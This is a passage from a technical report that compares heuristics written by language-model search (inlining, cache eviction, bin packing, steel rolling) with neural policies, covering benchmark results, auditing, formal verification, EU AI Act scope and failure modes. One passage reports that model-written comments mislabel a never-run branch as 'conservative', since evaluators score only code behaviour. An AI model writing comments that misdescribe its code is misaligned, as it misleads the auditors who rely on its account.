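The first search improved quickly, beating the hand-written rule within a few dozen rounds, and then leveled off. The second began with more failures but kept improving. The 38 inputs reflect what engineers thought was relevant to inlining, which helped the first search early on but limited the information its rules could use.

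### Letting a tuner choose the numbers

A rule such as "inline any function with fewer than 25 instructions" has a structure and a number, and asking a language model to rewrite the code is a slow way to test whether 30 would work better than 25. In a third run, the model therefore wrote rules with adjustable numbers, and Vizier, the tuner AI-Propeller also uses, tried ten combinations of values for each rule. This run passed 5% after only 100 candidates, in about five hours.

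The share of invalid candidates also fell, from over 65% to 13%. Most of the drop comes from the tuner adding valid candidates, rather than from the language model writing better code. Suppose two of every three rules the model writes are invalid. If the tuner turns the one working rule into ten candidates, only two in twelve fail, or 17%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is more efficient "by construction." It still saves a lot of time, because the tuner can change a number without rebuilding the compiler.

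### What the evolved rule does

Chen and colleagues printed the evolved rule for small programs. It works in four steps:

1. Inline any function with fewer than 10 instructions.
2. Inline a function of up to 150 instructions if only one place uses it.
3. Inline a function that never writes to memory if its cost is low enough. The limit is 150 points if the function doesn't read memory either, and 75 if it does.
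4. For any other function, inline it if its cost is below a threshold.

The cost is a weighted count of instructions. Branches, calls and other instructions that control the order of execution cost 3 points each. Memory access, division and floating-point arithmetic cost 2, and most other instructions cost 1. The threshold starts at 25 and changes as follows:

| Condition | Change to the threshold |
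|---|---|
| The function is marked for small code | −20 |
| The function is marked as frequently run, but not for small code | +50 |
| Only one place uses the function | +80 |
| The function has more than five blocks of code | −5 |
| Each argument that is a constant | +10 |
| Each argument whose type matches what the function expects | +7 |

Suppose several places in a program call a function that takes three arguments and is marked to be optimized for size. The function has 4 control instructions, 5 that read or write memory, and 8 others, so its cost is 12 + 10 + 8 = 30. The threshold is 25 − 20 + 21 = 26, so the compiler does not inline the function. If one of the arguments is a constant, the threshold rises to 36 and the compiler does inline it. A constant may let the compiler simplify the inlined copy, as in the earlier example of a width and a height.

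Chen and colleagues consider the second step the rule's main insight, because the compiler can usually delete a function after copying it into its only caller. LLVM's hand-written rule is more conservative and is designed mostly to avoid growth. But the evolved rule never checks whether code in another file could also call the function. When it can, the compiler has to keep the original as well as the copy. The search measured whole programs, so this probably happened too rarely in the search application to outweigh the benefit.

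As in c12, some of the code has no effect. More than a dozen lines handle arguments whose types don't match what the function expects. But LLVM gives the rule the called function only if the call and the function have the same signature, so the types in these calls always match, and the 7 points are a bonus for every argument. In their 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues listed the penalty for mismatched types, which can never apply, among the features the search had newly discovered.

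Changing the numbers could cause a worse problem. If a function is marked for small code, has more than five blocks and has several callers, its threshold drops to 0 before the rule adds anything for arguments. The program stores the threshold as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. If an engineer raised the penalty for blocks from 5 to 6, the threshold for such a function with no arguments would wrap around from −1 to 4,294,967,295, and the rule would inline the function however large it was. The code takes the larger of 0 and the result, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the result has already wrapped around.

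The evolved rule has 143 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, while LLVM's hand-written rule has 2,115. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the evolved rule is easier to maintain. LLVM's rule covers both size and speed, and they don't know whether an evolved rule with the same scope would stay short.

### The results against the network

Chen and colleagues compared their best evolved rule with version 1.2 of Google's inlining network, the one then in use, in two tests. The percentages show how much smaller the programs were than with LLVM's hand-written rule:

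| Test | Evolved rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Search application, four versions a month apart | 5.75% to 5.95% | Slightly less |
| Average of more than ten production programs | 8.79% | 8.52% |

If LLVM's hand-written rule produced a 100 MB program, these average reductions would shrink it to 91.21 MB with the evolved rule and 91.48 MB with the network, a difference of about 270 KB. The evolved rule did better on most programs and the network on the rest. The averages are so close that a different set of programs could easily have reversed their order. In their talk, Chen and colleagues called the results "on par," which seems right.

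The second test is more impressive than the first because the rule was evolved using only the search application, yet it worked on unrelated software, including programs for embedded devices, with no further tuning. By contrast, Mamatha Ananda and colleagues, who used the same system, had to retune their code layout rule for Google Search.

It's unclear whether the printed rule is the one tested against the network. Chen and colleagues write that they used the best rule from their search, which presumably had tuned numbers. But the printed rule has round, fixed numbers such as 25 and 80, and none of the adjustable settings that the tuner requires. If the two rules differ, the test results are for a rule whose code readers don't have.

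### How fair the comparison was

A newly trained network might well have beaten the evolved rule. The network tested was about two years old and, according to a slide from the talk, had not been retrained. The compiler and the programs had both changed in those two years, while the evolved rule came from a search on recent versions of both. Trofin and colleagues had found that the benefit of their first networks shrank somewhat after four months. Google's last update to the network also cut the size of some cloud software by 0.7%, more than twice the gap between the two averages here.

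The network had gone two years without retraining and still nearly matched the new evolved rule. The four monthly versions of the search application cover only about three months of changes, so they don't show whether the evolved rule would still work well after two years.

Magellan also had a more accurate score because it measured the size of the finished program, whereas MLGO's training compiled random samples of files and measured each one separately. When the compiler combines the files, it can remove duplicate functions and unused code, so a choice that enlarges one file may not enlarge the program. Some of the evolved rule's advantage may come from this difference in scoring. A network could also train on finished programs, although each measurement would take longer.

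Chen and colleagues didn't directly compare evolved code and the network on the same inputs, though that may be the most revealing comparison. With the network's 38 inputs, evolved code reached 4.27%, while the network was only slightly below 5.75% to 5.95% on the same application. This suggests that the network probably made better use of those inputs than the code. However, the test dates differ, and the 4.27% rule had no tuner. A longer search with tuning might have closed the gap.

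The evolved code outperformed the network only when it could look up other information. Code has a practical advantage here, because the language model can add a fact to an evolved rule in a line or two, while a network would need compiler changes and retraining.

The computing resources the two methods need are hard to compare. The search took a day and a half, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many machines it used. In their talk, they praise AlphaEvolve for needing only hundreds of candidates to approach the best known results, but on another slide, about optimizing for speed, they write that it seems to need many more samples than neural methods. By January, they had written that it was unclear which properties, if any, make evolving code competitive with training a network.

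### Inlining for speed

Optimizing for speed is harder because Magellan has to run each compiled program, and timings vary. Chen and colleagues used Clang as the test program. They had already optimized it with other methods, including a profile of which parts run most often, so the remaining gains were small.

The starting rule, which never inlines, made Clang 33% slower than LLVM's hand-written rule did. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the search recovered most of that loss but stalled at 2.4% slower after 60 rounds. The newer Gemini 3 Pro started from the same rule and still hadn't beaten the hand-written one after 100 rounds, which took about a week. When the team then started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule in the older model's search, it reached a gain of 0.61%.

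The rule for speed resembles the one for size, with bonuses for constant arguments and for calls inside loops. If a call runs more than one-eighth as often as the function containing it, the rule multiplies the threshold by ten. The tuner set this multiplier to ten and the starting threshold to 200, the highest values allowed, so higher values might work better. It also set a penalty of 22 for functions that call themselves, but this has no effect because the outer checks reject those calls before the rule runs.

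The 0.61% comes from the same Clang benchmark that guided the search, so it may be too high for other programs. Chen and colleagues didn't test a network on this task. They write that earlier neural inliners had shown speed gains only on small benchmarks, without the other optimizations applied to Clang here.

They also searched for a rule that decides which values the compiler handles first in register allocation. They found one that gives every value the same score, so the compiler handles values in the order they arrive. The rule is very easy to read, and a large search workload ran only 0.15% slower with it than with LLVM's elaborate hand-written rule. MLGO's neural network makes a different decision in register allocation, so its results aren't comparable.

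### Whether the evolved rule has shipped

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues called the evolved inlining rule "Production Ready." The neural network was already in production by then, and their January paper still describes the network as the one in current use.

A week after the talk, Chen proposed adding an "evolution" mode to LLVM. The patch contained an empty template that never inlines, not the 143-line rule. Other engineers could use the template to start their own searches.

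LLVM's *InlineAdvisor.h*, from the development version of LLVM 23, lists four ways to make inlining decisions: the hand-written rule, a network built into the compiler, a network still in training, or a plugin. It describes the built-in network as the expected choice for production. LLVM's *InlineAdvisor.cpp*, from the development version of LLVM 24, has the same options and no evolution mode.

The evolved rule is therefore not an option in the public compiler. Google could be using it in its internal version or loading it as a plugin, but there is no public evidence of either.

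### Rules for what to evict from a cache

Researchers have also tried both neural networks and evolved code for deciding what to evict from a processor's cache. When the cache is full, the processor has to evict some data to make room for more. The classic rule, LRU, evicts whatever has gone unused the longest. The ideal choice is the data whose next use is furthest in the future, which a real processor can't determine in advance.

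Two neural policies try to approximate that ideal. PARROT trains a network on recorded memory accesses to imitate it. Glider trains a large network in advance, then transfers what it learned to a predictor small enough for a processor. *CACHEMIND* (Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues, 2026) says that learned cache policies remain hard to deploy, partly because they are brittle and their reasoning is opaque.

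The same group presents a readable alternative in *CACHEFORGE* (Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes an eviction rule in C++, a simulator called ChampSim tests it, and the model sees the best earlier rules when it writes the next one. The group compared 10,687 rules produced in this way. The fastest, called SPARC+, keeps track of which nearby data programs use together. The table shows how much faster the simulated processor ran with CacheForge's best rule than with each existing one:

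| Existing rule | How it chooses | CacheForge's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | Evicts the data unused for longest | 10.15% |
| MPPPB | Uses a perceptron, a very simple learned model | 7.89% |
| LIME | Uses a small trained classifier | 6.34% |
| ReD | Keeps data after seeing it reused | 3.64% |
| SHiP++ | Predicts reuse from the instruction that asked for the data | 3.12% |
| Hawkeye | Uses a small trained classifier | 2.71% |

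The table includes no deep neural network. Mhapsekar and colleagues discuss PARROT and Glider but didn't run either, and they also left out Mockingjay, a learned policy from 2022. The policy closest to one is MPPPB, which uses a perceptron that looks up a weight for each of 16 features of a memory access, such as the instruction that made it, and adds the weights. The perceptron has far less capacity to learn complicated patterns than the networks in PARROT and Glider.

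Every number in the study also comes from simulation. ChampSim replayed recorded memory accesses from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs, on a simulated single-core processor. The speed gains in the table are averages for the five programs that depend most on memory. For all 28 programs, Mhapsekar and colleagues report the hit rate, the share of requests for data already in the cache. CacheForge's hit rate was 5.73% higher than LRU's.

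But a higher hit rate doesn't necessarily make a program faster, because some hits are on data that the processor fetched in advance and isn't waiting for. Mhapsekar and colleagues found that many of the rules with the highest hit rates ran programs more slowly than the existing rules did. The result for all 28 programs is therefore weak evidence that the speed gains extend beyond the five.

CacheForge also produced two new versions of MPPPB. One was 0.14% faster than the original and needed about 30% less storage. The other needed about half the storage but was 1.54% slower. Both are still perceptrons, whose weights change as the processor runs. An engineer can read which features they use and how they combine them, but the code alone doesn't show which data they will evict.

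Mhapsekar and colleagues present readable code as a way to make hardware designers trust learned policies, but they didn't test how well people understood the rules. In their user study, 60 students with no background in cache design edited the prompt for the language model. Every graduate student and 88% of the undergraduates got a rule with a higher hit rate than LRU. So people can produce good rules without expertise, and perhaps without understanding them.

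### Whether readability cost performance

Google could apparently use a readable rule to make programs smaller without losing anything the network provided. That differs from Kohli's suggestion that a neural policy might get better results. But the evidence comes from one search and one old network, and the code probably did worse when it had only the network's inputs. CacheForge doesn't show how much performance a cache loses by using readable code, because it didn't include a deep network in the comparison.

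Google could settle the question for inlining by retraining its network on the current compiler, scoring it on finished programs as Magellan did, and repeating the test on the same ten or so programs. If retraining made programs built with the network another 0.7% smaller, as the last update did for some cloud software, the 100 MB program would be about 370 KB larger with the readable rule than with the retrained network.

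## What an auditor can check in code and in a network

If readable code loses little or no performance, as the inlining tests suggest, its value depends largely on what people can check in it. An auditor is an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, who wants to establish what the system can do, which inputs it uses, who approved it, and whether it meets a stated requirement.

An auditor has to look in release notes and review records to find out who approved a formula or a network, and a company can keep these equally well for both. To answer the other questions, the auditor has to examine the formula or the network itself.

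### Inputs, branches and past decisions

Borg's evolved function takes four numbers, and none of them identifies the job's owner. An auditor who reads the code therefore knows it can't favor one team's jobs over another team's identical jobs. Code that calls other functions takes longer to check. To list the information the best evolved inlining rule uses, for example, an auditor would have to follow every call it makes to the rest of the compiler.

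A network's inputs are just as easy to list, because it accepts a fixed set of numbers. It's harder to tell which ones matter, since training usually gives every input some weight. The auditor has to vary one input at a time and check whether the output changes.

Code sometimes needs the same test. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs that control the rolling of hot steel in a simulator. Each program decides how much to flatten a slab, how long to wait between passes, and how fast to turn the rollers. The researchers audited 174 of these programs, all of which receive the rolling force and the temperature. In tests, 92 never changed the roller speed in response to either.

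An auditor can also list the branches of a short program and look for an input that reaches each one. The best steel program has a branch that splits the last reduction into two gentler passes, but it never runs because an earlier line already uses a single pass to finish every slab that would otherwise reach it.

Most networks have no branches of this kind, but in a common design each hidden unit is either on or off, and outputs zero when off. A few tests can turn every unit on and off, but the network's behavior depends on which units are on together. Sixty units, as many as in MLGO's first inlining network, have about a billion billion combinations. Long programs have a milder version of this problem, since 20 independent if-statements allow over a million paths.

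To reproduce a past decision, the auditor needs the inputs and the exact version of the rule. For c14, the inputs include the order of the bins. A network also gives the same answer if the company has logged its inputs and kept its weights, though small numerical differences can appear when the software or the processor changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for programs that prove facts about networks. The organizers replayed each network in one fixed version of the software, because an output very close to a limit could otherwise fall on either side of it. Ordinary code that uses decimal numbers can produce the same small differences, so exact replay is not a reason to prefer code.

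Comparing two versions of a short program shows exactly what an engineer changed, such as a penalty lowered from 10 points to 8, but not how many decisions will change as a result. In the evolved inlining rule, raising one penalty from 5 to 6 could make the compiler copy functions of any size.

Retraining a network changes nearly all its weights, so comparing the old and new weights one by one is pointless. A new search can also return a program that looks nothing like the old one. In either case, the auditor can run both versions on the same logged inputs and study the decisions that differ.

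### Proving a property for every input

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, while a proof covers all of them. Suppose a data center requires that more free memory never lower a machine's score, other things being equal. A toy rule gives a machine two points for each free gigabyte up to 64 and one point for each gigabyte beyond that. It subtracts three points for each job already running. With *r* gigabytes free and *j* jobs running:

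score = 2*r* − 3*j*, if *r* is 64 or less

score = *r* + 64 − 3*j*, if *r* is more than 64

Up to 64 GB, each extra gigabyte adds two points, and beyond that it adds one. Both formulas give 128 − 3*j at 64 GB, so the score doesn't drop where the rule switches between them. Adding gigabytes therefore never lowers the score, however many jobs are running. If someone had typed 46 instead of 64 in the second formula, the score would drop by 18 points at the switch, and the proof would fail there.

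Now take a tiny network with the same two inputs and two hidden units, *a* and *b*:

*a* = max(0, *r* − 2*j*)

*b* = max(0, *r* − *j* − 20)

score = 3*a* − 2*b*

The score of this network can't jump, so the auditor only has to work out what an extra gigabyte does in each combination of units:

| Units that are on | Effect of one more GB | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | *r* is at most 2*j* and at most *j* + 20 |
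| Only *a* | +3 | *r* is above 2*j* but at most *j* + 20 |
| Both | +1 | *r* is above 2*j* and above *j* + 20 |
| Only *b* | −2 | *r* is above *j* + 20 but at most 2*j* |

In the last row, more free memory lowers the score. With 30 jobs running, a machine with 55 GB free scores −10, and one with 58 GB free scores −16. This can happen only with more than 20 jobs, so the requirement holds for machines that never run more than 20, but not in general.

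Verification programs can't list every combination in a larger network, so they calculate limits for each unit. Suppose the auditor cares only about machines with 40 to 100 GB free and at most 10 jobs. Then *r* − 2*j* is at least 20 and *r* − *j* − 20 is at least 10, so both units are always on and only one row of the table remains. If the limits don't show whether a unit is on or off, the program can use a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, then recalculates the limits for each.

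An engineer can also build the requirement into a network. In a network of this type, extra memory can't lower the score if no weight between free memory and the score is negative. The auditor can confirm this property by checking the signs of the weights, though the restriction might make the network less accurate.

Borg's function fails the toy requirement because extra free memory can make a machine a worse match for the job's shape. A more sensible requirement is that a machine with proportionally more of both resources never score lower. The function meets this requirement, since doubling both free amounts leaves *y*/*x* and *x*/*y* unchanged and halves *x* + *y*.

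### Automated proofs about heuristics

Siboni and colleagues used Z3, a tool that looks for inputs that break a requirement and can sometimes prove that none exist. It proved that all 174 steel programs never make a slab thinner than the target, exceed the limit on a single pass, or request a negative reduction. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

Requirements that compare two situations were harder to check. One was that the rolling speed must change in only one direction as the force increases. Z3 checks this by comparing two copies of the program that receive different forces. It proved the requirement for 45 programs and found counterexamples for two, and the other 127 were left to random testing. Z3 couldn't settle a similar requirement about thickness for any program, because they all read their limits from an array that the audit tool couldn't translate. Random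 tests found 13 programs that violated the thickness requirement.

A proof also covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. In one test, the best steel program had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and got it to 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly over the 3.4 mm limit for a single pass, so the program could not finish in one step and output a 0.5 mm pass instead. The simulator ignores passes under 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated that output until the test ended. It broke none of the safety requirements, but it never finished the slab. Siboni and colleagues note that one more requirement, that the program keep making progress when it can, would have exposed the problem.

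Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had a language model write heuristics and proofs together. The heuristics estimate how many actions a task still needs, and a standard search method is certain to find the shortest plan if the estimate is never too high. In one task, an elevator carries passengers to their floors. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, getting in and getting out, and each passenger already aboard needs one. The elevator also has to visit each floor where someone is waiting or wants to go. If two people are waiting on floor 3, one is aboard, and all three want floor 7, an elevator on floor 1 needs at least 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 actions.

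The language model GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a valid proof for all 13 types of task. Each proof applies to the exact code that the planner runs, and holds for any number of floors or passengers if the task passes some basic checks. With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs, solved 221.

Ordinary algorithms can also be verified. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how Claude Code writes and verifies published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. But no proof about Borg's formula alone could establish that it saves 0.7% of Google's capacity, because the saving depends on which jobs arrive.

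### How large a network people can verify

In 2025, eight teams entered the verification contest, which had 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The table shows some of its results:

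| Networks | Parameters | What the verifier had to settle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety in every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Advice over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | Limits on errors, and whether a larger input gives a larger output | 194 of 194 |
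| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Effects of small changes to chosen images | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Effects of small changes to chosen images | 123 of 200 |

A verifier can solve a problem by proving that the network meets the requirement or by finding an input that breaks it, as it did in 47 of the ACAS Xu problems. The VGG16 proofs cover only small changes to particular images, so they don't show how the network treats images in general. The transformers were harder to verify than a network about 2,000 times their size, partly because they use more complicated operations and partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases.

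MLGO's first inlining network has roughly 1,300 weights, about as many as the smallest controllers in the table, so proving a property for all its possible inputs looks feasible. Trofin and colleagues don't report trying. The database networks are also close to this report's subject, but the benchmark's designers simplified them to suit the verifiers.

Comparing two runs is harder for networks too. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that the verifier has to reason about how the runs relate, and that rough limits on each run can raise false alarms. In 2026 the contest adopted a format that can express such requirements directly, including ones about two different networks. An auditor could use it to check how far a retrained network's outputs can differ from the old one's. In a new benchmark called monotonic ACAS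 Xu, the winner disproved all 50 requirements. Ladner and colleagues don't describe those requirements, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network's outputs rise or fall steadily with an input.

Proving that a system follows a rule can be easier without a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks approximate large decision tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores those tables as compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. To check a rule that relates the speeds of two aircraft, an auditor can then build a graph of the forbidden cases and confirm that none of them also appear in the system's graph.

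Verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 contest, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. An early version of the audit tool that Siboni and colleagues built produced invalid proofs of the thickness requirement for 63 programs because it had kept an outdated value. LeanPlan reduces this risk by having a small, widely used proof checker confirm each proof. The contest's organizers hope to eventually require checkable proofs for networks too.

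### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand instead of adding explanations to ones they can't. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Nobody would need the original if the simpler model always agreed with it, but a simpler model that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

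One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime as an input, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see which inputs it leaves out. Rudin also reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

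Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are well organized and meaningful, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing methods did. Job scheduling and inlining also use meaningful inputs, such as free memory or the number of callers, so the near tie between Google's evolved inlining rule and its network fits this argument.

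The stakes of a bad inlining choice are much lower, though. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) separates high-stakes decisions from low-stakes ones such as online advertising, and inlining is closer to the low-stakes kind. But Rudin also recommends readable models for troubleshooting, and Kohli gave the same reason for wanting code in Google's data centers.

The best reply to Rudin is that an auditor can check a network without explaining it. A verifier works on the network itself, so its results don't depend on an imperfect imitation of the network. Checks applied outside the network don't depend on an explanation either. *Vulcan* (2025) reports that language models can write cache rules that perform well but don't reliably meet safety requirements. One remedy it describes is to have an existing rule pick eight items the cache could discard and let the new code choose only among those.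 The same limit would work for a network. On this view, a network with proven limits is safer than readable code that nobody has analyzed.

This reply works only for requirements that people can state in advance. A reader can spot c12's trouble with identical items from its scores, but to find the same trouble in a network, they would first have to think of testing identical items.

### When reading the code isn't enough

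An auditor gets this benefit only if the code is simple enough to follow. The evolved inlining rule has 143 lines, and AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds. Even c14, which has only four lines, is hard to understand. Siboni and colleagues found that the better steel programs tended to be longer and to trigger slightly more audit warnings.

Numbers in the code can be hard to judge. The best steel program slows the rollers when the force passes 70% of a limit it sets at 4,000,000. It flattens the slab most aggressively when the metal's grains are more than twice the target size. A metallurgist can judge whether these choices are plausible, but can't tell from the code why the threshold is 70% instead of 60%. The search kept the program because it scored well, and nobody may know whether the 70% threshold contributed. An auditor can change that number and rerun the simulator, which is easier than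 doing the same for each of a network's thousand or more weights.

Comments can mislead the auditor too. In the best steel program, a comment labels the branch that never runs as "conservative," so someone who relied on the comments would report a precaution that doesn't exist. This comment and the misleading one in the EoH rule arose because a language model writes the comments along with the code, but the evaluator scores only what the code does, so a false comment doesn't lower a program's score. An auditor might do well to delete the comments before reading the code.

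### Whether the EU AI Act covers a machine-written rule

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations." A hand-written version of Best Fit clearly qualifies for this exclusion. Borg's formula probably doesn't, because AlphaEvolve's language models wrote it, although Google's engineers chose the evaluator and the starting program.

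The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give further reasons to count an evolved heuristic as AI. Under the guidelines, a system can meet the definition because of how people built it, even if it no longer learns once in use. The definition excludes basic data processing, but a system qualifies for that exclusion only if it involves no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage. The Commission also lists search and optimization methods among the techniques that can make a system AI.

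Other passages in the same guidelines support the opposite conclusion. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, even if they use learned heuristics. One of its examples uses machine learning to divide power and bandwidth among a satellite's transmitters, which is much like dividing machines among jobs. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules. Borg's formula is a predefined rule once it is running, but Google used historical data to select it, and the Commission contrasts classical heuristics with learning from data.

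If the optimization exclusion covers Borg's formula, it might also cover a neural network that does the same job, since the satellite example uses machine learning. Being readable wouldn't give the formula any legal advantage in that case.

It's also unclear how much human work it takes before a machine-written rule counts as defined by people. Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own packing rule after studying c12 and c14, so people arguably defined it. An engineer who approves an evolved function without changing it probably hasn't defined it, but many cases would fall between these two.

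The European Commission's guidelines don't settle the question. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on the law blog Data Protection Report, complained that the draft's examples had no obvious underlying logic and magnified the contradictions in Recital 12. The Commission writes that no automatic test is possible, that the guidelines aren't binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it says it will update them as new cases arise.

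For job scheduling and inlining, the answer may make little difference, because the Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. It would matter more for a formula that ranks job applicants, since the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Two companies could then have different legal duties for the same formula, because a person wrote one copy and a language model wrote the other.

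## How each fails, and how the failure is found and repaired

An evolved rule or a neural policy can pass an audit and still make bad decisions in use. The live inputs may differ from those used in the search or training, or a rare combination of ordinary inputs may expose a weakness. The arithmetic may break down, or the objective may leave out something the operator needs. Both can fail in all of these ways, but the repairs often differ.

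### Ten packing rules on unfamiliar items

Sim and colleagues ran ten bin-packing rules on 6,064 cases from 12 datasets. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million units, and each case had between 27 and a million items. Five of the rules were classics: First Fit, Best Fit, Worst Fit, Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open at a time) and Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first). The other five were c12, c14, the EoH rule, and two more evolved rules, FS2 and EoC. FunSearch produced FS2 using the same kind of items as c12. The EoH researchers evolved EoC as code without English descriptions.

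The ranking uses the average percentage of bins above a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the size of a bin:

| Rule | Place overall | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1st | First or tied for first on 10 of the 12 datasets |
| c12 | 2nd | Tied for first on one dataset |
| EoC | 4th | First on the Weibull dataset, tied for first on another |
| FS2 | 8th or higher | First on one dataset |
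| EoH rule | 8th or higher | Never first on a dataset |
| c14 | 10th | Best or equal best on one case out of 6,064 |

Sim and colleagues rank FS2 eighth in two passages and the EoH rule eighth in a third, so the order of those two is unclear. But c14 came last on every dataset. If a perfect packing needed 100 bins, Best Fit would use about 106 on average and c14 about 213.

Sim and colleagues don't trace these results to particular lines of code, but the algebra suggests some reasons. c12 gives the same score, 0.99, to every gap of 22 units or more. In a bin of 10,000 units, nearly every gap is that large, so most bins tie and the program takes the first one in the row. With large bins, c12 therefore behaves almost like First Fit, which probably explains much of c12's second place.

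c14 depends on the units of measurement. Suppose bins hold 100 units, an item of size 10 arrives, and the row contains an empty bin, a bin with 90 free, and more empty bins. c14 puts the item in the partly full bin. Now write every size in units a tenth as large, so that the item is 100, the bins hold 1,000 and the partly full bin has 900 free. The packing problem is the same, but c14 opens a new bin. One term in its formula has grown tenfold, from 10 to 100, while another has stayed at 81.

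An operator who switched from gigabytes to megabytes could therefore change c14's decisions even if the jobs stayed the same. Nine of the 12 datasets use bins of at least 1,000 units, far larger than the ones c14 evolved on. Bin size can't fully explain c14's poor results, though, because it also came last on the Weibull dataset, where bins hold 100 units.

Anyone can check the effect of the units in a few minutes, and c14's four lines had been public since 2023. But the published warnings came from running the rule. The EoH researchers found that it did worse than Best Fit with bins of 500 units, and Sim and colleagues later found much larger losses. People can read code without asking what happens with larger bins.

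### Retuning the constants

Changing a few numbers is the easiest way to repair a rule, so Sim and colleagues tried it. They ran a tuning program on four of the evolved rules, with 5,000 trials on five cases drawn from the same kind of items each rule had evolved on. EoC has only two constants, so they tried every combination of values in a small range and found nothing better than the original.

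Over the whole benchmark, tuning improved c14's result by 0.88% and FS2's by 0.63%, but made the EoH rule's result 1.01% worse and c12's 2.50% worse. A 0.88% gain is too small to fix a rule that uses twice as many bins as it should.

Tuning even made c12 worse on familiar items. On the OR4 cases, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above Best Fit's 4.94%. Five cases were probably too few to tune it on.

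Sim and colleagues also generated 900 new cases with item sizes from 20 to 100, the range that c12 and FS2 had evolved on, by searching for item orders in which one rule beat all the others. They found 100 for every rule except Next Fit. FS2 came within 1% of the winner on 28% of the cases it hadn't won, while Best Fit did so on 12%. On the 12 outside datasets, the figures were 27% for FS2 and 40% for Best Fit. FS2 seems to cope well with new orders of familiar sizes, but less well with new sizes.

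None of these tests included a neural policy. There is no reason to expect a network to be accurate far outside its training data either, and the usual repair is to retrain it on the new kind of input. MLGO's networks kept most of their benefit for four months, but their inputs changed much less in that time than when bins go from 100 units to a million. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether evolved heuristics or neural policies fail worse on unfamiliar inputs.

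Neither is likely to produce an error message, since every placement c14 makes is valid. An operator can notice the problem by simulating the old rule on the same jobs and comparing the number of bins.

### Arithmetic faults and crashes

EoC's formula divides by the square root of the gap, which is zero when an item fits exactly. In NumPy, the Python library these rules use, the result is normally infinity, so EoC chooses the exact fit and the fault does no harm. But the formula also multiplies by the logarithm of the item's size, which is negative for sizes below 1. If an engineer writes sizes as fractions of a bin, then for an item of size 0.5, a bin with exactly 0.5 free scores minus infinity, and EoC avoids the perfect fit.

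The EoH rule raises *e* to the power of the gap, and the result is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number once the gap passes about 709. NumPy treats the result as infinity, which correctly makes that term of the score zero. Python's math library would stop with an error instead. An engineer can repair either rule in a line or two, as with the zero-request case in Borg's function. Surrounding code can also reject any score that isn't a finite number and use an older rule for that decision.

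Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, found more serious faults in longer programs. Their tool, AIChilles, searches for inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written one it replaced. In 30 programs from three search systems, it found 49 weaknesses: 25 slowdowns, 11 cases of excessive memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of worse decisions.

One program that crashed decides how many copies of each expert in an AI model to run. The original version adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the most work per copy, and then recalculates the loads. To save time, the evolved version adds as many as 20 copies at once from a list of the busiest experts. If the model has only 8 experts, the list has 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth.

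An engineer could stop the crash by limiting each batch to the number of experts. But a batch of 8 would then give every expert one extra copy, even if one of them had most of the work. The crash shows which line is faulty, but the best repair may be elsewhere. Going back to adding one copy at a time would fix both problems but lose the speed that the evolved program had gained.

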